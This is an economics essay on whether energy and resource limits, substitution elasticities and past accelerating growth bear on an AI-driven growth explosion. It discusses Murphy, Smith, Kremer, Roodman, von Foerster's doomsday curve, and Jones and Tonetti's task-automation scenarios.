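A ceiling on energy use limits output only if output per unit of energy, Z in the equation Y = ZW, also has a maximum. A factory raises this ratio by wasting less heat, and a film studio raises it by making a better film with the same lights and cameras.

If the energy supply were fixed, a growth explosion of either type would require output per unit of energy to double in less and less time. But almost all the statistical evidence comes from economies that grew by a few percent a year while their energy use also grew.

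### Whether energy would become almost free

The physicist Tom Murphy argues in *Limits to economic growth* (2022) that output cannot keep growing on a fixed supply of energy and materials. He accepts that some activities, such as counselling, gambling and trade in fine art, use few physical resources. If physical activity stops growing when it makes up half of the economy, and total output keeps growing by 2.3% a year, or tenfold a century, physical activity will make up 5% of the economy after one century and 0.5% after two. Food, energy and materials would then cost people almost nothing, although nobody could live without them and their supply could not increase.

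Murphy considers this absurd, because one person could then afford to buy the whole supply and raise the price. Physical goods must therefore keep some minimum share of the economy, and growth has to stop once they fall to that share. If the minimum is 25%, total output only doubles after physical growth ends. Better efficiency would not postpone the end for long, because electric motors already turn 80 to 90% of their electricity into motion, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light.

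The economist Noah Smith answered an earlier version of this argument on his blog, Noahpinion. He argues that air is essential and finite, yet it is free and nobody tries to corner the market. Anyone who tried to buy up all the energy would raise its price with each purchase and would probably lose money. Smith also describes a world in which most people live as uploaded minds in a simulation, where new goods need very little energy. If 100 people refuse to join, their standard of living may stop rising, but total output can keep growing.

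The example of air is a weak reply to Murphy's argument. Air is free because there is more of it than anyone wants, whereas the argument is about an economy that already uses all the energy it can get. The simulation is a better reply, but computers need energy too, so the question becomes how much value each computation can produce, instead of each unit of energy.

Murphy's calculation also leaves out an important case by assuming that physical goods do not become more expensive relative to everything else. In a Cobb-Douglas economy where people spend half of their income on physical goods, that share would stay the same and the goods' relative price would rise in step with output. Nobody could buy the whole supply cheaply, because it would cost half of the world's income. Total output could still grow by 2.3% a year if the non-physical half grew by about 4.6% a year, or a hundredfold each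 century.

The disagreement is therefore about the elasticity of substitution between physical goods and everything else. If it is above one, physical goods shrink to a tiny share of spending, but only because people are content with other things instead. If it is below one, growth stops, as Murphy expects. The warning sign would then be a rising share of income spent on physical resources, rather than the vanishing share that Murphy finds absurd. Food is an obvious example of a physical good that other things, such as films, cannot replace.

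Human wants might also limit growth. Smith expects growth to end when people are satisfied, perhaps because technology has changed their desires. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) points out that even the rich have only 24 hours a day to consume. A collector with a hundred cars cannot drive them all, so most of them are closer to savings than to consumption. This limit could apply even with unlimited energy. It would not take effect immediately, because output also includes investment, and an economy can grow for some time by building machines that build more machines.

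### The argument from atoms

Holden Karnofsky makes a more general argument in *This Can't Go On* (2021), similar to one the economist Robin Hanson made in 2009. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The Milky Way probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Economy B, the Type I example of explosive growth, would reach that multiple much sooner, in about year 255.

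This argument covers ideas and experiences as well as goods, because storing an idea takes matter and having an experience takes a brain or a computer. But it depends on a limit to the value people can get from each atom. A finite number of atoms has a finite number of arrangements, so one arrangement must be the best. This does not show how much better than the present that arrangement would be. Even 300 coins can land in about 10⁹⁰ combinations of heads and tails, far more than the number of atoms in the galaxy, so there are enough arrangements for a long series of improvements.

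The argument is persuasive because it is hard to imagine what could make one person's life 10⁷⁰ times as valuable as another's. But this is a judgement about human minds, and counting atoms cannot confirm it or help in assessing a rise of only a thousandfold or a millionfold.

### What real GDP measures

The usual measure of output is gross domestic product (GDP), and real GDP is GDP with inflation taken out. It does not measure a physical quantity. Statisticians work out how much the output of each good has grown since the year before, and weight each growth rate by the good's share of spending:

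growth of real GDP ≈ s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + …

They then chain the yearly growth rates together. If physical goods make up 40% of spending and their output does not grow, while digital goods make up 60% and their output grows by 5% a year, real GDP grows by 3%.

The growth rate of real GDP depends on the share of spending that goes to each kind of good. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between digital goods and other goods is 0.5. As digital goods become plentiful, their price falls so fast that people spend a smaller share of their income on them. After 50 years that share has fallen from 60% to 12%, and real GDP grows by only 0.6% a year, although the output of digital goods still grows by 5% a year.

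New goods are hard to fit into this system because they have no price from the year before. Statisticians usually add a new good once it has been on sale for a while and count its growth from then on, so they miss much of the gain from having the good at all. When a new model replaces an old one, they try to estimate how much of the price difference reflects better quality and count that part as extra output. A phone that buyers value 3% more than last year's model counts as 1.03 phones, even if it contains the same materials and uses the same electricity.

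If every year's phone were 3% better in this sense, measured output would rise 19-fold in a century even if the number of phones produced each year stayed the same. Real GDP can therefore rise for ever while physical output stays constant, provided that buyers always value the next version proportionally more than the last. The statistics can only show whether buyers have done so up to now.

Some chained indexes can rise even if nothing improves. Suppose apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and people buy two apples and one pear. The next year the prices are swapped, and people buy one apple and two pears. The year after that, prices and purchases return to where they started, and the cycle repeats. At the previous year's prices, output rises from 4 to 5 every year, so an index chained with those prices grows by 25% a year while the economy only alternates between two states. Many European countries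 chain their real GDP with the previous year's prices. The United States uses a formula that averages two calculations and gives zero growth in this example. Real economies do not alternate like this, so the error is usually small, but a thousandfold rise in a chained index does not necessarily mean that anyone would consider the final state a thousand times as good as the first.

Part of the dispute is therefore about words. As Smith notes, Murphy accepts that life could keep improving on a steady supply of resources, but calls this development rather than growth. Economists would call it growth, and real GDP would include at least some of it. The choice of word matters a great deal for a claim that output itself must stop rising, though not for estimating how many power plants an economy needs.

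### The share of income that goes to natural resources

Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, measured the resource share since 1970 to find out whether a larger population would make people poorer by spreading resources more thinly. They counted income from fuels and minerals in the ground, timber, cropland and pasture. The global share was recently about 3%, and it fluctuated, mainly because of fossil fuels, but had no trend.

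The steady share is informative because the inputs changed so much. The world's population doubled over the period, and both capital and labour grew faster than the use of fossil fuels, farmland, fresh water, timber or wild fish. Eden and Kuruc combine these facts in a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution, ε:

change in ln(resource share / other share) = ρ × change in ln(resources / other inputs), with ρ = (ε − 1)/ε

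The share has no trend, so the left side is about zero. The ratio of resources to other inputs fell, so ρ must be zero and the elasticity of substitution must be one, which is the Cobb-Douglas case.

Eden and Kuruc also calculate how wrong this would have to be to change their conclusion. The resource share would have to rise tenfold, to about 30%. If resources halved relative to other inputs, a rise that large would require an elasticity of substitution of about 0.2. This is reassuring for a halving, but AI could bring a far larger change. The table below starts from a share of 3% and applies the same formula to threefold and thousandfold increases in capital and labour relative to resources.

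| Elasticity of substitution | Resource share after a threefold increase | Resource share after a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 3.4% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 3.9% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 8.5% | 97% |

After a threefold increase, the first three rows differ by less than one percentage point, a difference that ordinary swings in the oil price could easily hide. Half a century of data might therefore rule out an elasticity of 0.5, if technological progress did not specifically save resources, but could hardly distinguish 0.8 from one. After a thousandfold increase, those two values give very different results. Eden and Kuruc say they have little confidence in extending their result far outside historical experience.

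Trammell and Korinek cite the low and steady share as a reason to think that no hard resource limit is close. That is a fair conclusion about the next few doublings of output, but today's prices may contain very little information about a distant limit. In theory they should contain some, because an oil field owner who expected a large price rise would keep the oil in the ground, which would raise the price now. Harold Hotelling's standard model of this behaviour predicts that the price of an exhaustible resource, minus the cost of extracting it, rises at the rate of interest. But resource prices have stayed flat or fallen over long periods, and economists have no agreed explanation.

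The price of one resource can also stay low because people replace it with another. Farmland has hardly expanded since 1970, yet the world now feeds twice as many people. Farmers achieved this partly with synthetic fertilizer, pumped water and machinery, all of which take energy. An economy that had reached its limits for both land and energy could not save one by using more of the other.

A small share of income can also understate how much an economy depends on a resource. An article in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, makes this objection about energy, which accounts for only about 4% of costs in the US national accounts. When Germany lost its cheap Russian gas in 2022, the wholesale price rose by nearly 400%, and makers of chemicals, glass and metals cut, stopped or relocated production. Germany's economy still grew that year, partly because companies could import goods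 that took a lot of gas to make, which the world as a whole could not do.

The objection is right about large losses of energy but largely wrong about small ones. Suppose two economies start with the same energy share, 4%, but the elasticity of substitution is one in the first and 0.2 in the second. If the energy supply falls by a tenth, output falls by 0.4% in the first economy and 0.5% in the second, so the two would be hard to tell apart from a small loss alone. If the supply falls by nine tenths, output falls by 9% in the first and 78% in the second.

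### How easily an economy can replace energy

A more direct way to estimate the elasticity is to see what companies do when energy becomes more expensive. *Capital-Energy Substitution and Shifts in Factor Demand* (Koetse, de Groot and Florax, 2006) combined 156 estimates from 21 studies of industrialized countries. Its measure is the percentage by which the ratio of capital to energy rises when energy becomes 1% more expensive and the price of capital stays the same.

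The estimated elasticity depends on the kind of data. Studies that follow an industry over time give about 0.26, studies that compare different places at the same date give about 0.83, and studies that combine both methods give about 0.51. A common explanation is that data over time mostly capture quick reactions, while differences between places also reflect decades of investment. The 2008 version of the analysis, *Capital-energy substitution and shifts in factor demand*, likewise finds that the technical potential for substitution is large, especially in the long run in North America.

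These figures suggest that the elasticity rises with time, but they do not establish that it stays below one in the long run. The 0.83 is the sum of two estimates with standard errors of 0.11 and 0.21, so a value of one is within the margin of error. It might also be too high, for two reasons. Koetse and colleagues left out clearly negative estimates because a negative value makes no sense in theory, and this removes errors in only one direction. And a region with expensive energy may use less of it by making fewer energy-intensive products and buying them from elsewhere, which the whole world cannot do.

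Koetse and colleagues also looked at whether companies buy more equipment in total when energy prices rise. In studies that compare places, they do. In studies that track changes over time, they buy slightly less, because the drop in production caused by higher costs outweighs the incentive to invest in more efficient machines. A sudden energy shortage could therefore slow the investment that would eventually relieve it.

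*Production Functions for Climate Policy Modeling* (van der Werf, 2007) estimated elasticities of substitution from data on industries in 12 rich countries and found them considerably below one. Most climate models of the time used 0.4 or 0.5 between energy and other inputs, and some used one. Van der Werf found that these choices generally had no empirical basis. The method relates changes in energy use to changes in prices over short intervals and treats steady improvements in technology separately. It therefore measures how well companies can substitute one input for another using the technology they have, rather than what they could achieve after decades of new inventions.

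The lowest estimates come from Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2019), in *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity*, who studied fossil fuel use in the United States from 1949. The share of income spent on fossil fuel closely followed the fuel's price. If the price doubles and the share nearly doubles too, companies must be using almost as much fuel as before. Using two statistical methods, they estimated the elasticity within a year at 0.054 and 0.005, so output and fuel use are nearly in fixed proportion in the short run.

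Over longer periods, research changes the proportion. Hassler and colleagues use their production function to infer from the data that energy-saving technology improved by only 0.1% a year until 1973, and by about 2.5% a year after the oil price shocks. Other technology improved more slowly when energy-saving technology sped up, which suggests that companies moved a limited number of researchers from one to the other. The timing fits the idea that scarcity causes people to find ways around it, although other changes of the 1970s, such as the growth of services, may have contributed.

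If energy-saving technology keeps responding to prices, Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson's model predicts that fossil fuel will take about 7% of income in the long run, or up to 14% with a different way of estimating the trade-off between the two kinds of research. If the technology improved too slowly and did not respond to prices, the share would eventually reach 100%. *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (2021), the published version, draws the same general conclusion that consumption can keep growing, with a modest energy share, even if energy prices rise for ever. Their global model in *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (2022) also combines low substitution in the short run with much higher substitution in the long run.

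Eden and Kuruc's elasticity of one and Hassler and colleagues' elasticity near zero are therefore both consistent with the same steady resource share. The difference matters greatly for an AI-driven economy, because more machines can make up for scarce energy only in the first case.

In the 2019 model's long run, output grows by 1.9% a year while fossil fuel use falls by 1.5% a year, so energy-saving technology has to improve by 3.5% a year. At that rate, each unit of fuel supports about 950 times as much output after two centuries. The model has no physical limit that would prevent this. The growth rate comes from six decades of data in which energy-saving technology less than tripled, so it is an extrapolation and cannot be evidence that such gains are possible.

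Even if all the researchers in the model worked on saving energy, energy-saving technology would improve by only about 18% a year, so output could not grow by 30% a year on a fixed energy supply. The 18% ceiling is uncertain, because no economy has come close to it. Hassler and colleagues also hold total research constant, whereas automated research could increase it enormously.

### Decoupling

Studies of decoupling compare the growth of output directly with the growth of energy or material use, without using a production function. Decoupling is relative if resource use grows more slowly than output, and absolute if resource use falls while output grows.

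The world has achieved only relative decoupling of energy use from output. Energy use has grown by roughly 2% a year and output by roughly 3%, and Murphy finds that energy use per unit of output has fallen by about 1.1% a year. In 2024, according to the IEA, energy demand grew by 2.2% and the world economy by 3.2%. Do the Math's *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011) puts the growth of US energy use since 1650 at 2.9% a year, a roughly 30,000-fold increase.

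Absolute decoupling is more common in single countries, but many of the best-known examples concern carbon dioxide. A country that replaces coal with solar power can cut its emissions without using less energy, so these examples are weak evidence about growth under an energy ceiling. Haberl and colleagues (2020) reviewed 835 studies in *A systematic review of the evidence on decoupling of GDP, resource use and GHG emissions*. They found that relative decoupling was frequent for materials and emissions, but long periods of absolute decoupling were rare.

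The review found much less decoupling for useful exergy, which is the energy that does work after losses in power plants, engines and boilers. Countries have reduced their use of primary energy, such as coal and crude oil, largely by losing less of it in conversion. That can continue only until the losses are small, and fuel-burning power plants cannot eliminate theirs because of Carnot's theorem.

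Imports make national figures overstate decoupling. If a country closes its steelworks and buys steel from abroad, its own energy use falls, but the world's may not. Murphy cites a study of Switzerland in which much of the apparent decoupling came from moving industry to other countries. *The material footprint of nations* (Wiedmann et al., 2015) avoided this problem by assigning raw materials to the country that finally consumes the product. Across 186 countries, a 10% rise in GDP went with a 6% rise in material use. This is still relative decoupling, but by this measure several rich countries that had seemed to be growing without using more materials no longer appeared to do so.

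Some countries still show absolute decoupling after this correction. Vogel and Hickel (2023), in *Is green growth happening in high-income countries?*, counted the emissions from imported goods and found that 11 rich countries had reduced carbon dioxide while their economies grew between 2013 and 2019. They objected that the reductions were too slow, since at the rates these countries had achieved, a 95% cut in emissions would take more than 220 years on average. Supporters of green growth can reply that clean energy has become much cheaper since then and that policy can speed up the change. Neither side's case depends on growth faster than a few percent a year.

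For an AI-driven explosion, it matters a great deal whether energy use per unit of output has been falling because time has passed or because output has grown. The historical data fit either explanation, because output has mostly risen over time.

Suppose output grows by 20% a year, and so rises a thousandfold in 38 years. If energy per unit of output keeps falling by 1.1% a year, it falls by only a third in that time, and energy use rises about 660-fold, more than enough for waste heat to warm the planet by 6°C. If energy use instead grows two thirds as fast as output, as it has in recent decades, it rises 100-fold, well below what that much warming would require.

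## The historical record of accelerating growth

The data on decoupling come mostly from a period when the leading economies grew at a fairly steady rate. Over a much longer period, growth accelerated. World population grew faster and faster, with interruptions, for thousands of years until the 1960s. World output rose roughly in step with it until about 1800, because most people lived near subsistence. This long record resembles a Type II path more closely than any other does.

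### The forecast for 13 November 2026

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster, with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published an article in *Science* called *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They had collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because animals compete for food. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might cope better with its environment and grow faster. The curve that best fitted their estimates was

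population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

Because the exponent is close to one, population roughly doubles each time the number of years left before the curve reaches infinity halves. This is hyperbolic growth with φ at about 1. The curve reaches infinity at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, plus or minus five and a half years. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen tells Gibbs (2026) that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday.

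The table compares the curve with later estimates. The estimates up to 1950 come from a series by the economist Michael Kremer, as DeLong (1998) summarizes it. The others come from Inter Press Service, Our World in Data (2022) and Statistics Times' *World population*.

| Year | Curve | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 million | 170 million |
| 1000 | 187 million | 265 million |
| 1500 | 362 million | 425 million |
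| 1750 | 684 million | 720 million |
| 1950 | 2.4 billion | 2.5 billion |
| 1974 | 3.6 billion | 4.0 billion |
| 2011 | 12 billion | 7.0 billion |
| End of 2022 | 47 billion | 8.0 billion |
| July 2026 | 480 billion | 8.3 billion |

In 1960 the typical gap between the curve and the estimates was only 7%. The fit for ancient times looks worse now, because Kremer's figure for the year 1 is nearly 80% above the curve.

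The forecast did well for three decades. MacEachern (2026), in *Scientists predicted Friday Nov. 13, 2026 would be 'Doomsday'*, says population fell behind the forecast in about 1993, while Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has it still ahead in 1994. But the acceleration had ended much earlier. Population growth peaked at 2.28% in 1963, according to Statistics Times, when the forecast curve required only 1.6%. Population therefore ran ahead of the curve, which took thirty years to catch up. With the 1963 growth rate, von Foerster's equation would have given an infinite population in about 2007, twenty years earlier than he predicted.

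The margin of error measured only the scatter of the data around the curve, so it did not account for the possibility that growth would stop following the curve.

Human population could not have followed the curve to 2026 in any case, because people cannot reproduce fast enough. If every couple had eight surviving children and a generation took 25 years, population would quadruple each generation, growing by less than 6% a year. The growth rate on the curve passes 6% in about 2010. Human reproduction has a minimum generation time, so by Ord's theorem a population cannot become infinite at a finite date even with unlimited land and food.

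### More people, more ideas, the same land

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) gave an economic explanation for the acceleration. Once someone invents a better plough, everyone can use the design, so a population with twice as many potential inventors should improve its technology about twice as fast. The model combines this with Thomas Malthus's theory that population grows until income per person falls back to subsistence.

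Land is the fixed factor in this economy, and people multiply on it as machines do in the automated Cobb-Douglas economy. If land earns a share θ of income,

population growth = g / θ

where g is the growth rate of technology. With θ at one third, a 1% improvement in technology makes room for about 3% more people before income is back at subsistence. Since g is proportional to population in Kremer's model, so is population growth, and that gives a hyperbola like von Foerster's. Scarce land kept people poor without stopping the acceleration, because each addition to the population also sped up the search for ways to use the land better.

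The Malthusian half has good support. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared countries before industrialization and found that better land and technology led to larger populations but not to lasting gains in income.

Kremer tested the prediction about growth with population estimates going back to one million BC and found that the growth rate was roughly proportional to population through most of history. If it were exactly proportional, the last column of this table, which uses DeLong's figures, would be constant.

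| Period | Population growth per year | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to 1000 BC | 0.03% | 2.0% |
| 1000 BC to 1 | 0.12% | 1.3% |
| 1 to 1000 | 0.04% | 0.21% |
| 1000 to 1500 | 0.09% | 0.28% |
| 1500 to 1750 | 0.21% | 0.38% |
| 1750 to 1850 | 0.51% | 0.55% |
| 1850 to 1950 | 0.73% | 0.42% |
| 2026 | 0.83% | 0.10% |

The rule works fairly well between the year 1 and 1950, when the last column varied by a factor of less than three while population rose 15-fold. But in earlier periods, small populations grew several times as fast as the rule implies.

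Kremer's second test compared societies that had lost contact with one another. At the end of the last ice age, melting ice raised the seas and cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the rest of the world. All these regions had started with similar technology, so those with more people should have advanced faster. By the time European ships arrived, technology was most advanced in Europe, Asia and Africa, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania, which matches the order of their initial populations. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the world population series, but it covers only four regions, which also differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

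A larger population may not explain the whole acceleration either. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) simulated an economy with the same feedback between people and ideas. In that simulation, the most important cause of modern growth was arguably a change in institutions, such as property rights, that let inventors keep more of what their inventions earned.

### Roodman's random-growth model

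Von Foerster's curve does not account for random events such as plagues, wars or lucky inventions. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) used a model that includes random shocks and fitted it to gross world product, the total output of all countries, since 10,000 BC. In the model, the expected growth rate depends on a power of output, and Roodman estimated that power from the data. The estimate could have implied exponential growth, but the best fit was hyperbolic.

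Starting from output in 2019, the model predicts an almost certain explosion, with a median blow-up date of 2047. Roodman calls this implausible but does not think it discredits the method. Output is the model's only variable, so nothing in the model can weaken the feedback as the economy grows. The model also does not easily reproduce the stable growth of recent decades.

For each date, the model gives a range of likely values for output. Roodman (2026) reports that most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these ranges. That is too many, because only about a fifth would fall there if the model had the right amount of randomness. Either history was less random than the model assumes or the people who compiled the early figures smoothed them. The close fit is also to the past, when the feedback was working, so it gives little reason to trust the date of 2047.

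Roodman also analyzes a version of the model in which natural resources respond to economic activity. Output then stays finite, but an explosion can turn into an implosion. He takes the tendency to explode as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long term, and considers a wide range of future paths credible.

### One curve or several jumps

When data are sparse, steady growth interrupted by a few sudden jumps in the growth rate can look like a smooth hyperbola. Robin Hanson has described history this way, as successive eras of foraging, farming and industry in which output doubled roughly every 250,000 years, 1,000 years and 15 years respectively. On this view there may be another jump, but there have been too few to estimate its date or size with much confidence. A series of exponential eras also has no blow-up date.

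*Global population*, an analysis of data from about 10,000 BC to 2023, finds that population growth changed course several times, including around the fall of the Roman Empire. In the table above, growth in the thousand years after the year 1 was about a third as fast as in the thousand years before it. Random shocks like those in Roodman's model could produce such a slowdown, so the slowdown is stronger evidence against an exact hyperbola than against a hyperbolic tendency.

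The quality of the data is a more serious problem. Scholars have often estimated prehistoric populations by multiplying the area that people inhabited by the population density of modern hunter-gatherers. Growth in such estimates shows people moving into new continents, which they may have done because the climate changed and not because their technology improved. One of DeLong's two methods for estimating income per person before 1820 inferred it from population growth, so the resulting output series cannot provide independent evidence that output and population accelerated together.

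TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) reports that adding United Nations figures up to 2023 to Kremer's data weakens the association between population size and growth rate. The newest data are much better than the earlier data. They add only a few years, but these have a large effect because they contain the largest populations on record.

### What ended the acceleration

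Kremer's feedback depends on extra output leading to a larger population. This stopped happening during the demographic transition, in which death rates fall as a country develops and birth rates fall later. At first, the drop in deaths made the population grow even faster. Then parents had fewer children, and further growth in output raised incomes instead of the number of people. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* puts the turning point at about 1966, when about 3 billion people were alive.

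This happened before land or food ran out. Cohen says that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The formula did not, but the article ends by discussing how to reduce the average family to slightly more than two children, for example through taxes. It estimates that this would require roughly halving the birth rate from its 1960 level, and MacEachern notes that the rate is now slightly below half that level. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls from conversations with von Foerster that the forecast was tongue-in-cheek and meant to make people act on population growth before finite resources forced them to.

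Rising incomes are only part of the explanation for falling birth rates. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) describes work by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who find that humanity is now probably having too few children to replace itself. The recent fall has been concentrated in poor and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women, and none of the usual explanations fits this pattern. The United Nations (2024) expects world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

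A factor missing from a model can thus halt growth that the model fits well. This is a reason to distrust the date of any predicted singularity, but it doesn't show that growth will stop at the limit critics expect. In the 20th century, Raymond Pearl and others predicted a series of ceilings on world population, and *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* notes that population passed them all. *Footprints to singularity* added the depletion of the natural world to a model of accelerating growth and predicted that population would peak at 7.2 to 7.6 billion between 2018 and 2023. Population passed 8 billion in 2022 and is still growing.

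### Whether machines would restore the link

Coefficient Giving argues that growth accelerated over the last 10,000 years because people could accumulate labour, capital and technology together. After the demographic transition, labour stopped growing in response to output, and growth in the leading economies became steady. If AI could do the work of people, extra output could again buy extra workers, this time chips and robots. Companies would build them whenever they were profitable, and could build them much faster than people raise children. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) likewise considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion if the historical pattern continues.

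If this argument is right, the last 150 years may be a poor guide to an automated economy, but that does not mean the older pattern would return. Output per person in the leading economies grew at a steady rate over that period, even though they built enormous numbers of machines, because the machines still needed people. Machines would count as extra workers in Kremer's sense only if AI replaced people in nearly all tasks, including research. Research may also have become harder since the years Kremer studied, which would weaken the feedback for both machines and people.

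Machines might also go through a demographic transition. People stopped turning extra output into more children even though they could afford to, and owners or governments could likewise decide to stop turning it into more machines. Competition makes this less likely, since firms and countries that kept building would outgrow the rest. By the same reasoning, families with many children should by now be pushing birth rates back up, but Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, find no rebound where birth rates have fallen low. However, selection among families takes generations, while a company that reinvests its profits can overtake its rivals within a few years.

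If machines restored the link, physical limits would matter more than they did for people. Human population growth slowed long before it reached any of these limits, but the number of machines could keep rising until land, energy or waste heat stopped it.

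## Simulations of AI-driven growth fitted to data

Machines can restore the old link between output and the number of workers only as fast as they take over people's tasks. Several groups of economists have fitted models to data to estimate how fast growth would then accelerate. Their estimates range from growth of 2.5% a year in 2075 to infinite output within six years of automating one kind of research. The models share most of their feedback loops, so the estimates differ largely because of how quickly machines take over tasks and how much the remaining tasks limit output.

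### Production as a chain of tasks

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the US economy as a long list of essential tasks. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, ε, is 0.3, so they are strong complements and the scarcest ones limit output. Within a task, however, a machine can completely replace a worker, and firms switch once the machine costs less for the same work.

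When a machine replaces a worker on a task, the two cost the same, so productivity does not jump. It rises afterwards because machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate the difference at 3.6 percentage points or more a year for private business since 1950. If wages and machine rental prices stay the same, a machine that costs as much as a worker today will do the same work for about half the worker's cost in twenty years. At the computer industry's rate of 9.5 points a year, it will do the work for about a seventh of the worker's cost.

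According to this account, past growth depended on moving more and more tasks to machines. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while machines kept improving at the old ones, the economy would have lost at least 87% of later productivity growth.

The measure of automation is the least reliable part of the work. No official statistics record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list 150 essential tasks for each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in different years. By these estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true rate were half that, the smallest gap between machines and people that fits the data would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and most of the explanation for past growth would be lost.

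### What unlimited software would add

Suppose some tasks became free and unlimited overnight, and that people now spend a share s of income on them. Jones and Tonetti show that output would rise to

new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(ε/(1−ε))

This is the earlier formula for the ceiling that a scarce resource puts on output, but the scarce input here is everything except the unlimited tasks. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy. The next table gives the rise in output for software and for two larger groups of tasks.

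| Elasticity of substitution | Software (2% of income) | A third of income | Half of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 240% | 700% |

Jones (2026) concludes in the lecture slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that infinite software would make people just 2% richer. That figure assumes an elasticity of 0.5, and the value of 0.3 in the March paper would more than halve it. The larger groups represent cognitive work, which is anything a person could do remotely with a computer. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work earns a third of income. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a later article by Jones raises this share to half and finds a gain of 19%, which matches the first row of the table.

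These are one-off gains, not growth explosions, and they come from a deliberately narrow calculation. It counts only tasks that software does today, although unlimited software might also design drugs or run factories, and it leaves out any effect on research. It also keeps the output of all other tasks unchanged, which assumes that displaced office workers do nothing. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, automating tasks that account for a third of income would raise output by 48% instead of 19% at an elasticity of 0.3, and would double it at 0.5.

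The history of computing is a test of this reasoning, though only for machines that could do a few human tasks. Conversable Economist quotes Jones's estimate that the computing power on an ordinary desk is now about 100 million times that of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet Jones's slides put the income share of information technology at only around 3 to 4.5% of output since 1985. If computing had been a gross substitute for other inputs, such a steep fall in its price should have raised that share enormously.

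### Jones and Tonetti's scenarios

In the full model, machines also take over tasks in research. New ideas improve machines, firms use machines for more tasks, output rises, and a fixed share of output funds more research. Jones and Tonetti simulate this feedback loop from 2020 with two sets of values. In the first, the past pattern of private business continues, and in the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. For each set, they consider three long-run outcomes: machines eventually do every task, the share done by people shrinks towards zero without reaching it, or people keep 3% of tasks forever.

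| Machines improve as in | Ending | Growth of income per person | Eventual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | Machines do every task | 2% in 2020, 2.5% by 2075 | infinite income |
| Private business | Human share shrinks towards zero | 2% in 2020, 2.5% by 2075 | steady growth of 19% |
| Private business | People keep 3% of tasks | 2% in 2020, 2.5% by 2075 | growth falls to about 0.5% |
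| Computer industry | Human share reaches or approaches zero | 4.2% in 2020, 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 | infinite income before 2060 |
| Computer industry | People keep 3% of tasks | fast at first | growth slows to the pace at which people improve |

The scenarios in the first three rows end very differently but look the same for about 75 years. In all three, income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would have been with steady growth.

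The run in the fourth row begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the usual US rate. Its date of "before 2060" is therefore better read as "within forty years of growth rising above its historical rate" than as a forecast for a particular decade. The slides from May 2026 include a faster version, called "Moore's Law Everywhere", in which growth starts at 4.7% and reaches 13% by 2040.

Which type of path the economy follows when the human share shrinks towards zero depends on the loop gain, which has to exceed one for an explosion. Jones and Tonetti approximate it from observable quantities:

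loop gain ≈ [rate at which people improve + automation rate/(1 − ε)] / growth rate of total output

They set people's rate of improvement at 0.5% a year and total output growth at 3%. The table shows how the result changes with the other two inputs.

| Elasticity of substitution | 1.7% of remaining tasks automated a year | 2.5% a year | 4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.98 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
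| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.8 |

Private business falls in the first column and computers in the last. Jones and Tonetti's exact value for private business is 0.95, which gives the steady 19% growth in the table of scenarios. At 0.90, growth would settle at 9%, and above one it would explode. Nobody can measure automation accurately enough to tell these cases apart, so the 19% is close to meaningless as a forecast. The values for the computer industry are far enough above one that moderate errors would not change the type of growth.

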